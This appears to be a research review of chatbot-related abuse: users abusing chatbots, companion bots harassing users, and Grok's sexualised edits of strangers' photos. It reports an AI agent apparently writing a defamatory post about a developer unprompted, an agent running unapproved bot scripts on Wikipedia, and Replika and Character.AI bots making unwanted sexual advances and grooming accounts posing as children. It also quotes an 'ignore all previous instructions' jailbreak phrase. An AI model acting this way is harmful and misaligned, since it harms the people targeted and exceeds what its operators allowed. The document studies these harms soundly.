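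Outsiders can't check the operator's story, because there are no public logs beyond the agent's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh, the target of the attack, gives his own careful guesses at the odds: 75% that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His reasons for favouring the first explanation include the speed of the research and writing, and a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity.

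Whether this was trolling depends on which explanation is right. If the operator ordered the post for fun, a person used a chatbot to troll someone. If the agent wrote it without being asked, no person was looking for amusement, and "defamation" is probably a better word.

Shambaugh's account is also the closest thing to evidence about effects on a target. He wrote that he could handle a blog post, but he worried about how an employer's AI tools might interpret it. He later estimated informally that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, which it later admitted.

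In a second, less clear case, Wikipedia editors had an agent called TomWikiAssist blocked in March 2026 for running unapproved bot scripts, Gizmodo reported. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes the agent's blog posts complaining about the editors, and The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* adds that the agent filed a conduct complaint against some of them. But according to Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'*, a human operator directed the protest posts, which would mean that a person was using the agent in a dispute with Wikipedia.

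Two cases are too few to show how common such attacks are, and there is no obvious register of them. Matias (2026), who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked on the social network Mastodon in November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, whether anyone was collecting examples. Anyone compiling a register would also need a way to tell agents from people. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

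### Simulated trolls, human trolls and the missing field studies

Field evidence on people who troll with language models is just as thin. Researchers have studied organised political bot networks, but those mainly try to persuade. The closest thing to a field test of trolling was a stunt by the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher in 2022. He trained a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse, and used it to run bots there. By Kilcher's count, the bots posted about 15,000 messages in 24 hours. This shows how easily one person can flood a forum, but nobody measured how the messages affected readers, who were already using an unusually hostile forum by choice.

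Some research on chatbots and trolling involves no human targets. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) had language models play all the participants in online discussions, including trolls, while another model acted as facilitator. The aim was to test facilitators cheaply before trying them on people. With careful instructions, even models with safety training stayed toxic throughout a discussion, so the study shows that a model can play a troll on request. However, the researchers warn against treating a model's behaviour as a guide to people's without further studies to confirm it.

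Other work uses language models to detect human trolls. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) reviewed papers from January 2022 to September 2024, including eight on trolling and 37 on hate speech. It cites earlier research in which victims engaged with the troll in 26.9% of incidents, often with some emotional distress. Those trolls were people, and targets might react quite differently to a chatbot or to a person who is obviously using one. The survey excluded studies that asked participants about their own experiences, though such studies could show how being trolled affects people.

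## How often do people abuse chatbots, and does it harm anyone?

Most abuse of chatbots happens in private, without the audience that trolls want, and usually only the company running the chatbot can see it. Researchers estimate that people mistreated the chatbot in about 0.9% of a collection of 1.5 million messages sent in 2023. In most of those messages, people pressed it to break its rules or write sexual content. Insults and threats were rarer.

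It is much less clear whether this harms anyone. In one small experiment, people who had scolded ChatGPT wrote harsher emails soon afterwards than people who had praised it, but no study covered here follows abusive users over time.

### Early estimates and ConvAbuse

Early estimates vary a lot. *ABUSE*, a workshop announcement (De Angeli, 2005), cites "anecdotal evidence" that 20–30% of what people said to chatbots in public places was abusive. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with US customers for abusive keywords. They found abuse, most of it sexually explicit, in about 5% of the material, and cite earlier figures of 11% and 30%.

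Some studies also measure the share of users who are abusive, while others measure the share of messages. If 10% of users are abusive in one out of every twenty messages they send, and they send as many messages on average as other users, only 0.5% of all messages are abusive.

Keyword searches miss subtle abuse and wrongly flag harmless swearing. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) instead had people read 6,837 user messages from three systems, all older than ChatGPT.

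| System | Purpose | Period | Messages | Share of labels that were abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA (a later version) | Imitating a psychotherapist | 2002–2007 | 2,670 | 21.2% |
| Alana v2 | Social chat through Amazon's Alexa | 2017–2018 | 2,652 | 27.2% |
| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger | 2019–2020 | 1,515 | 6.7% |

Eight gender studies students labelled the messages, and at least three of them read each message alongside the exchange before it. They scored each message from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (a strong attack or incitement to hatred), and any score below zero counted as abuse. They also recorded the target and type of abuse.

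Overall, 20.4% of the labels were for abuse, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often people abuse chatbots, because the researchers oversampled ELIZA and Alana conversations containing words from lists of profanities and hate terms. They labelled all of CarbonBot's messages, so its 6.7% is the only figure that can be used as a rate, and it describes a single sales bot that told users it was recording them.

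The corpus is more useful for showing what the abuse was like. Users directed 92% of it at the system itself. Sexual harassment made up 39.65% of the abuse, sexism 19.44% and attacks on the system's intelligence 12.41%. More than half of the abuse was sexist or sexually harassing, and some messages were both.

Alana, which had a female voice, received more sexual and sexist abuse than the other two systems. Its voice may have contributed, but Alana also had different users and a different purpose. ELIZA also has a female-sounding name, but the researchers suggest a name alone may not be enough to evoke strong gender stereotypes.

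### Counting abuse in 777,453 conversations

Zeng and colleagues had far more data, and theirs came from chatbots built on large language models. Their 777,453 English conversations with 25 models date from April to August 2023 and contain about 1.5 million user messages. Because that was too many to read, the researchers relied on two automatic detectors.

At least one of two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns. The first detector is a lexicon of text patterns for eight kinds of mistreatment, including insults, threats, sexual coercion and jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a chatbot ignore its rules). The second is a set of labels from OpenAI's moderation software, which came with the data and mark content such as harassment, hate, sex and violence.

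The two detectors agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce. The researchers compared the lexicon with the harassment and hate labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The detectors agreed on 97.2% of turns, but both flag so few turns that they would agree on 96.8% even if each flagged the same number at random. They therefore gained only about 0.4 of the 3.2 percentage points available above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.12.

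Their results differ mainly because they detect different things. "Ignore all previous instructions" is an attack on the chatbot, but the moderation software doesn't flag it because it contains nothing toxic. A request for a racist joke is toxic but isn't an attack on the chatbot.

The 4.96% figure overestimates mistreatment because it includes sexual and violent content that users merely asked for. Counting only lexicon matches and the harassment and hate labels lowers the figure to 3.00%.

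To estimate how many of the remaining flags were right, the researchers then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, check samples of the flagged turns. A lexicon flag counted as correct only if the user was speaking to the chatbot in their own voice, rather than quoting someone, writing fiction or asking for a translation. A moderation label counted as correct only if the content was aimed at the chatbot. The table gives rounded estimates for all the flagged turns, based on these samples.

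| Flagged by | Turns | Share of flags that were correct | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Harassment and hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |
| **Total** | **44,999** | | **13,500** |
| **Share of all user turns** | **3.00%** | | **0.90%** |

Flags for jailbreaks were correct 82.4% of the time and flags for sexual coercion 73.1%, compared with 30% for insults and 11.5% for profanity. After correction, jailbreaks account for 0.35% of all turns and sexual coercion for 0.32%. By the same method, insults, threats and abusive swearing together account for roughly 0.13%, or one turn in 800, not counting any that only the moderation labels caught. The 0.90% figure probably overstates how much abuse, in the usual sense of insulting or degrading language, these detectors found, because it includes attempts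 to get around a safety filter.

However, the detectors miss some cases. One of the researchers read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, none of them a plain insult. If that rate held for all unflagged turns, the total would be above 10%. A sample of 29 turns from one part of the data can't support that estimate, but the missed cases show that the true rate could be higher than 0.90%.

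### Why some models receive more hostility

Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations, the share of conversations flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model.

To check whether FastChat-T5 provoked its users, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, sent before the model had replied, from later ones. Across models, the flagged share of first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, a 36-fold difference, or 15-fold after they removed duplicates. The flagged share of later messages ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%, about a sevenfold difference. Most of the variation therefore existed before the models had replied, and it reflects who used each model and what they wanted from it.

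This comparison relies on the moderation labels, though, and most of those flags marked requests for toxic content. The thirteenfold spread probably reflects how often people ask each model for content such as racist jokes more than how often they insult it.

### Apologies, errors and human likeness

Users were more likely to be hostile just after a chatbot apologised. The lexicon flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology as hostile, compared with 1.66% of other replies to the chatbot. After Zeng and colleagues accounted for refusals, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation, the odds of hostility were 56% higher following an apology, and still 25% higher once they also accounted for whether the user was already hostile. The pattern appeared in 20 of 23 models.

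Across models, the relationship ran the other way. Models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47).

Both results can be true. Chatbots tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, and about 57% of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or a non-answer, so users who receive an apology often have a reason to be annoyed. But the models that apologise most have generally had more training in being polite and helpful, so they may frustrate people less overall or attract calmer users. Researchers would need to add or remove apologies at random to find out whether the apologies themselves provoke or calm people.

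There is better evidence that errors provoke abuse. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, gave 175 people either a humanlike or a less humanlike chatbot. Both worked properly, and neither led to more frustration or aggression than the other. In a second experiment, with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, especially among impulsive people.

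In that experiment, human likeness made the chatbot's errors more frustrating, but it also made people more satisfied with the service, which reduced frustration. When people lashed out, they were less likely to use highly offensive words against the more humanlike chatbot.

Keijsers and colleagues analysed 283 conversations with Cleverbot and found more verbal aggression and sexual comments when the chatbot seemed more human. They didn't vary anything about the chatbot, so the cause is unclear. Provocative messages may have drawn livelier replies. The experiments by Brendel and colleagues are better evidence about causes. Frustration would also explain why, in logged conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of messages flagged for insults, threats, profanity or hate rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth.

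### Who could be harmed?

Cercas Curry and colleagues object to the abuse of chatbots because it imitates the misogyny and harassment that women experience. They briefly discuss whether the abuse is wrong in itself, but they call the question controversial and don't argue that it is.

Abusive users may get less help, a harm they can avoid by being civil. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, a scripted user with a harmless task became steadily more insulting over five messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the conversation without offering to resume in 24 of 48 runs. Claude Fable 5 always said it was still available but did visible work on the task in only seven runs, while Grok 4.5 did visible work in 44.

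Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that offensive material can harm the mental health of people who label it, and note that this is easier to monitor in locally recruited staff than in online crowdworkers. They didn't measure the effect on their own eight labellers, and no study covered here measures it for chatbot logs.

### Does the abuse spill over to people?

The most serious concern is that people who get used to abusing chatbots will treat other people worse. A related concern is that abuse of female-voiced assistants reinforces sexism. Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), makes both arguments in UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026). She argues that users learn from female voices and deferential replies that it is acceptable to insult and sexualise "her". To show the scale of the abuse,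 she cites 95,000 sexually harassing messages that a Brazilian bank's chatbot received in one year. Without the total number of messages, we can't tell whether that is a high rate, and the figure doesn't measure how the senders treat women.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran the most direct test, an experiment reported in *How Human is AI?*. They randomly assigned US workers with supervisory jobs to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while completing two tasks. Participants then wrote an email to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a product test. Among the 151 emails analyzed, those from people who had blamed ChatGPT were more hostile than those from people who had praised it (average ratings of 2.08 and 1.21) and expressed more disappointment.

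This is weak support for spillover. Bernays and colleagues report significant differences in the emails only between blame and praise, so praise may have made people kinder rather than blame making them harsher. The researchers also told participants what tone to use, and measured the effect once, shortly afterwards.

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) found that interacting with an AI can affect how people then judge others, even without any abuse. In two studies with 1,261 people in total, participants who had worked with an AI then rated another person's work more negatively than those who believed they had worked with a human. So when someone is hostile to another person after using a chatbot, abusing the chatbot isn't necessarily the cause.

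Outside the laboratory, people who abuse machines seem to be more abusive in general. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) compared 20 Twitter users who had abused one of two robots' accounts with 20 who had tweeted at the robots without abuse. About 15% of the abusive group's other tweets were abusive, compared with 3% of the other group's. Abusing robots could have made people more abusive elsewhere, but they could also have been hostile already or going through a bad period. The researchers collected 25 tweets from before each user's message to the robot and 25 from after it, but they report only the combined rate, so we can't tell whether anyone became more abusive afterwards.

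Some people have proposed the opposite, that venting at a machine relieves anger and so spares other people. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* discusses one such proposal, which includes a cushion that shakes when stabbed, and argues that venting this way is more likely to give people practice at aggression than to relieve their anger. *If it doesn’t have a soul, it doesn’t hurt?* cites earlier research in which expressing aggression, even at symbolic targets, tended to increase it. Neither paper directly tests whether insulting a chatbot also increases aggression.

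Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, argue against assuming that abuse of chatbots spills over into how people treat each other. They note that insults to a chatbot can be playful, and that researchers have largely reassessed earlier claims that video games make people violent. They are more concerned about sexist remarks made to an assistant in front of other people, who may take them as a sign that such remarks are normal. They cite research in which men with hostile sexist attitudes were more likely to defend gender inequality after exposure to sexist humour. They also worry that submissive replies written by developers can make abuse seem normal. Both routes are plausible, but the evidence comes from jokes and games rather than chatbots.

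### What would a good test look like?

Lima and Morisseau call for controlled experiments combined with studies that follow people over time. The experiments would need a neutral control group large enough to separate the effect of abuse from the effect of praise, and would need to measure how participants treat real people before and after. To test for sexism, researchers could vary the chatbot's gender and compare how participants treat women and men afterward.

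Asking people to harass a chatbot for weeks would raise ethical problems, and people who insult it on request may differ from those who do so by choice. A company could instead randomly vary how its chatbot responds to users who are already abusive. Cercas Curry and Rieser had 472 people rate replies to sexual harassment, and they rated polite refusals most appropriate, but such ratings don't show which replies stop the abuse. If one kind of reply did reduce it, researchers could check whether those users also became less abusive elsewhere, although the reply itself, rather than the drop in chatbot abuse, might have caused that change.

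Foote and colleagues' Reddit trial shows that this kind of follow-up is feasible. Recruiting participants would be difficult, though, because linking their chatbot logs to their behaviour elsewhere requires consent, and most people invited to that trial didn't take part.

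## How often do chatbots abuse or sexually harass their users?

There is no reliable estimate. The main studies count harmful messages in screenshots that users chose to post, or complaints that users chose to write, so they show what chatbots have done but not how often. Migliarini and colleagues did measure how often Grok used insults, but they studied public replies on X, which are a poor guide to private chats with a companion chatbot.

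The evidence shows that Replika made sexual advances to many users who didn't want them, and that Character.AI bots joined in romantic and sexual role-play with accounts registered to children.

### Screenshots from Replika users

Zhang and colleagues downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. They used software to extract the text from screenshots in the posts and to distinguish the chatbot's messages from the user's by their position on the screen. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users.

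Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts and found harmful behaviour by Replika in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o coded the rest, bringing the total to 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29.3% of the collection. GPT-4o probably labelled a larger share of excerpts harmful than the researchers would have. At the researchers' rate, the total would have been about 8,000.

Zhang and colleagues report each type of harm as a percentage of the harmful cases. The last column below shows the same counts as percentages of all 35,390 excerpts.

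| Replika's behaviour | Cases | Share of harmful cases | Share of all posted excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | 10.0% |
| *Sexual misconduct only* | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship, such as ignoring the user's feelings | 2,676 | 25.9% | 7.6% |
| False information | 1,931 | 18.7% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | 2.7% |
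| *Verbal abuse only* | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Encouraging or acting out substance abuse or self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The 9.4% figure therefore doesn't mean Replika was abusive or hateful in almost one in ten conversations. Even the last column covers only what people posted.

"Harassment and violence" is also a broad category. More than half of it is physical aggression and antisocial behaviour, such as pretending to rob a bank, and much of that happened in role-play. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave Replika a virtual weapon to see what it would do. Sexual misconduct and verbal abuse, which are closer to what most people mean by harassing or abusing a user, together make up 2,336 cases, or 6.6% of the posted excerpts, although some of the verbal abuse was aimed at other people.

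### Complaints about sexual advances

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800.

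That is 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected. The true share of reviews is probably higher, since nobody checked the ones that GPT-3.5 didn't flag, and the length limit removed the most detailed accounts. Neither figure measures the share of users affected, since most people never review an app.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
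| Persistent advances, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic messages followed by a prompt to pay | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop the behaviour | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

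A review can appear in more than one row. Some users received advances even after they had said "no" or "stop" several times or told Replika that they had a partner. Others received them despite choosing a setting such as "friend" or "brother."

In the complaints about payment, Replika typically sent a blurred sexual image and then offered a subscription to reveal it. One user received such an offer at the seventh message. Luka, the company behind Replika, had to build the blurred image and the payment prompt, whereas a language model can produce an unwanted flirtatious line without anyone intending it.

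Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors, including one who claimed to be in elementary school, but nobody could verify their ages. These reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear. Adults and users of unknown age described feeling uncomfortable, disgusted or watched, and a few reported panic attacks or said the app had traumatised them. In 24 reviews, users who had wanted support said the sexual messages got in the way. The reviewers described real distress, but their reviews are too short to show how long it lasted.

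The timing of the complaints suggests that Luka's decisions affected how often this happened. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, though at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews around that December, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too. They fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. Press coverage in the same months may have prompted some people to complain, so the selfies may not explain the whole peak.

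### Who starts it?

Whether the user or the chatbot starts a harmful exchange affects both who is to blame and how to prevent it. Developers need to stop chatbots from making unprompted advances, but when the user starts, they have to decide when the chatbot should refuse, change the subject or join in. Zhang and colleagues would hold developers most responsible when the chatbot both starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out. When the user starts it, they would fault the company for missing safeguards. They don't report how many of their cases fell into each group.

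Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, tried to count how often the user or the chatbot sent the first harmful message. They collected more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion chatbots, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. They ran OpenAI's moderation software on every message and treated a score above 0.5 as extremely harmful. About 27% of the conversations contained at least one extremely harmful message.

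The researchers conclude that users "overwhelmingly" start harmful exchanges, but their counts of first harmful messages show a much smaller lead.

| Type of content | Turn 1: user | Turn 1: chatbot | Turns 2–4: user | Turns 2–4: chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |

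On the first turn, users produce much more sexual and self-harm content than chatbots, somewhat more harassment and slightly more violent content. After that, chatbots produce more of everything except self-harm content. Over all four turns, the totals for sexual content are 1,268 for users and 1,262 for chatbots. Some of the chatbots' later messages were probably replies to something harmful from the user, but the counts don't show how many.

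The first turn in a screenshot also may not be the first turn in the conversation. Half of the conversations shown had five turns or fewer, so whatever led up to them is usually missing. This makes it hard to tell who started a sexual exchange, because the user may be responding to an earlier advance from the chatbot, or the chatbot may be following earlier instructions.

The evidence is better that chatbots usually play along with harmful messages from users. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies to such messages. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on only 61.3% of a sample of 100 replies, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between playing along and refusing is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain.

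A chatbot's behaviour towards one user may also depend on what other users have rewarded. By August 2021, Luka was running Replika on a model it had adjusted using feedback from its users. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research showing that most of those users were young men, who are more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If enough of them upvoted sexual replies, the model could have learned to send them to people who wanted a friend. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Luka can test it without the training data.

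Besides their own beginnings, posted conversations leave out the ordinary chats needed to calculate a rate of harassment, and any chats that users found too embarrassing or upsetting to share. When Chu and colleagues grouped Reddit users' responses to harmful posts by topic, more than a quarter of the topics were about humour and entertainment. People who post for laughs probably share a disproportionate number of extreme replies, including ones they provoked on purpose, which makes harassment look more common than it is. But someone who felt harassed has less reason to post on a forum where others may find it funny, and this makes harassment look rarer. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

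### Tests with accounts posing as children

Researchers can also talk to chatbots themselves instead of relying on posted conversations. For its report *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action worked with another, Heat Initiative, to test Character.AI. Adults posed as five invented children aged 12 to 15. They chose 50 bots that might appeal to these children, such as celebrities and fictional characters, and talked to each for 15 minutes, stating the child's age within the first five. They then had longer conversations with the 26 bots that asked questions and offered ideas of their own.

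In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

- 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation.
- 173 involved emotional manipulation or encouraged excessive use.
- 98 involved violence, or harm to the child or others.
- 58 posed a risk to mental health, for example by calling a child weak and pathetic.
- 44 were racist or hateful.

All the grooming came from bots playing adults. In one conversation, a bot playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a tester who had said she was 12. The tester replied that she felt the same. The bot later tried to start a sexual encounter, but Character.AI's filter blocked it.

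ParentsTogether Action doesn't say how many replies the bots sent, so its count of 669 can't be turned into a percentage. The testers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and the bots did in others, but the totals don't separate the two. Dropping the less talkative bots after the first round probably also raised the count.

Who raised the subject matters less when the user is a child, because a 12-year-old can't consent to a romance with an adult, and a curious one might well say what the testers said. The test is therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how often real children have such conversations.

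Other testers also got past the protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* describes both the age limits on companion apps and Character.AI's special safeguards for teenagers as easy to get around. It lists harmful sexual role-play among its main findings.

These results describe an earlier version of Character.AI. The company has since restricted chatting to adults, according to ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform to go 18+*. How much this protects children depends on how well the company checks ages. In August 2025, when the site still accepted users aged 13 and over, it didn't verify users' ages.

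### What teenagers report

Unlike the screenshots, reviews and tests, a survey can give a share of users. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, carried out in April and May 2025. Of the 758 who had used AI companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did (19% once or twice, 9% occasionally and 6% frequently).

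The 34% can't be read as the share of teenagers harassed by a chatbot, because respondents weren't asked what made them uncomfortable. The cause could have been a sexual advance, an insult, or a remark that sounded eerily human. The survey also counted general assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions, so the figure isn't specific to apps like Replika.

The figure could also miss some harm. Robb and Mann note that teenagers may not recognise inappropriate content as a problem, or may not want to admit to seeing it. About 8% of all the teenagers surveyed said they used companions for romantic or flirtatious interactions, and some of them may have had conversations like those in the Character.AI test without feeling uncomfortable. A survey that asked directly about sexual messages, both wanted and unwanted, would give a much better estimate of how often chatbots sexually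 harass their users.

### Users who want sexual or violent role-play

Many adults use companion chatbots because they want sexual or rough role-play, so a study that counts all of it as harm will overstate the problem. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the descriptions that users write when they create bots on Character.AI, using 1,468 of the most popular bots and a random sample of 1,000.

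| Feature of the description | Popular bots | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession | 18% | 9% |

One bot, called "Mafia Boss Fling", had exchanged more than 130 million messages with users. Another bot's description made the character abusive and invited the user to win his love. A toxicity classifier might flag many of that character's replies, even though the user had picked a bot described as abusive.

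Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much, partly because the company had tightened its filters. But some users reported unwanted advances, including during parent-child role-play, and one warned other users about a bot that had described sexual coercion. The study doesn't show how often bots went further than their users wished, because the bot descriptions record what creators wanted rather than what the bots then said.

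The studies of harm differ in whether they take the user's wishes into account.

| Study | What it counts | Does it separate wanted from unwanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Sexual behaviour that reviewers complained about | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sexual remarks that users objected to, sexual content involving minors, and any simulated violence | Mostly for sexual content, but not for violence |
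| Chu and colleagues | Messages with a high score from moderation software | No |
| ParentsTogether Action | Replies that testers judged harmful to a child | No, since the users were supposedly children |
| Robb and Mann | Anything that made a teenager uncomfortable | Only through the user's discomfort |

The difference matters most for Chu and colleagues' 27%. Their examples of harmful exchanges include consensual sexual role-play and a user claiming to have murdered the chatbot's family. The software scores the words and doesn't measure whether the user was enjoying the story.

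However, users who agree to one kind of scene haven't agreed to every kind. One reviewer in Namvarpour and colleagues' study had paid for Replika's "romantic partner" setting and complained that the chatbot then assaulted them in role-play. In an excerpt collected by Zhang and colleagues, a user pretended to fall to the ground and was shocked when Replika pretended to shoot them in the head.

Namvarpour and colleagues suggest letting users set limits at the start and giving them a safeword that always works. If companies adopted this, they could also measure what fraction of the time a chatbot continued after a user said the safeword.

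## What is known about harassment, fraud and privacy loss carried out through chatbots?

Chatbots can harm people who have never used one. In the largest documented case, around January 2026, users of X used Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or sexualised. Two published estimates put the total at 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, but nobody has counted the people in them.

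Even less is known about how many people have been victims of fraud or privacy loss through chatbots. In experiments, language models have matched human experts at writing phishing emails and won more trust than human scammers. National fraud statistics can't show how much money people lose to scams that use these models. Researchers and journalists have found private chatbot conversations exposed online and shown that chatbots can talk users into revealing personal details, but they know little about what happened to those users afterwards.

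### How Grok came to edit strangers' photos

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that Grok's public account on X could make images from March 2025 and edit them about a month later. (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.) In July, xAI gave Grok a new image model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's.

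On 31 December, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and demand for Grok's images rose sharply. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

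Unlike earlier "nudify" apps, Grok did this in public. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photo, and Grok would post the edited version in the same thread, where the person and their followers could see it. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the 50,000 were replies, and 97.5% of those were replies to someone else's post.

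### How many sexualised images were there?

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the center's figures. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) describes a separate count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, which covered a single day in early January.

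| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of images | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% | No total |
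| Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudified" images | Not given | 6,700 an hour |

These figures are reasonably consistent. Conger and colleagues' total works out at about 8,300 images an hour, not far from Oh's figure. The center's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. The center also counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, including ordinary beach photos.

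None of these figures measures how many images were made without consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the center didn't assess whether people had agreed to the edits. The 3 million would therefore include pictures like Musk's own, which he evidently didn't mind. No one has measured the share made without consent, but it is probably large, given how often people called on Grok under someone else's post.

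On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, and over the following week it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire, according to later AI Forensics figures cited by the Privacy Commissioner. So the company greatly reduced the problem within days. However, outside researchers can't sample images made in private on Grok's separate app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content.

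### Images of children

The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimated total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, even if every image was labelled correctly. The figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and the center's definition of "sexualised" is probably broader than most legal definitions of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nonetheless describes it as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

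Bouchaud's figures are also easy to misread. An AI model judged that 2% of 20,000 images, or about 400, showed someone aged 18 or younger, but many of those weren't sexual. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the 20,000 images, compared with the center's 0.5%, though Bouchaud looked mostly at the days before demand peaked.

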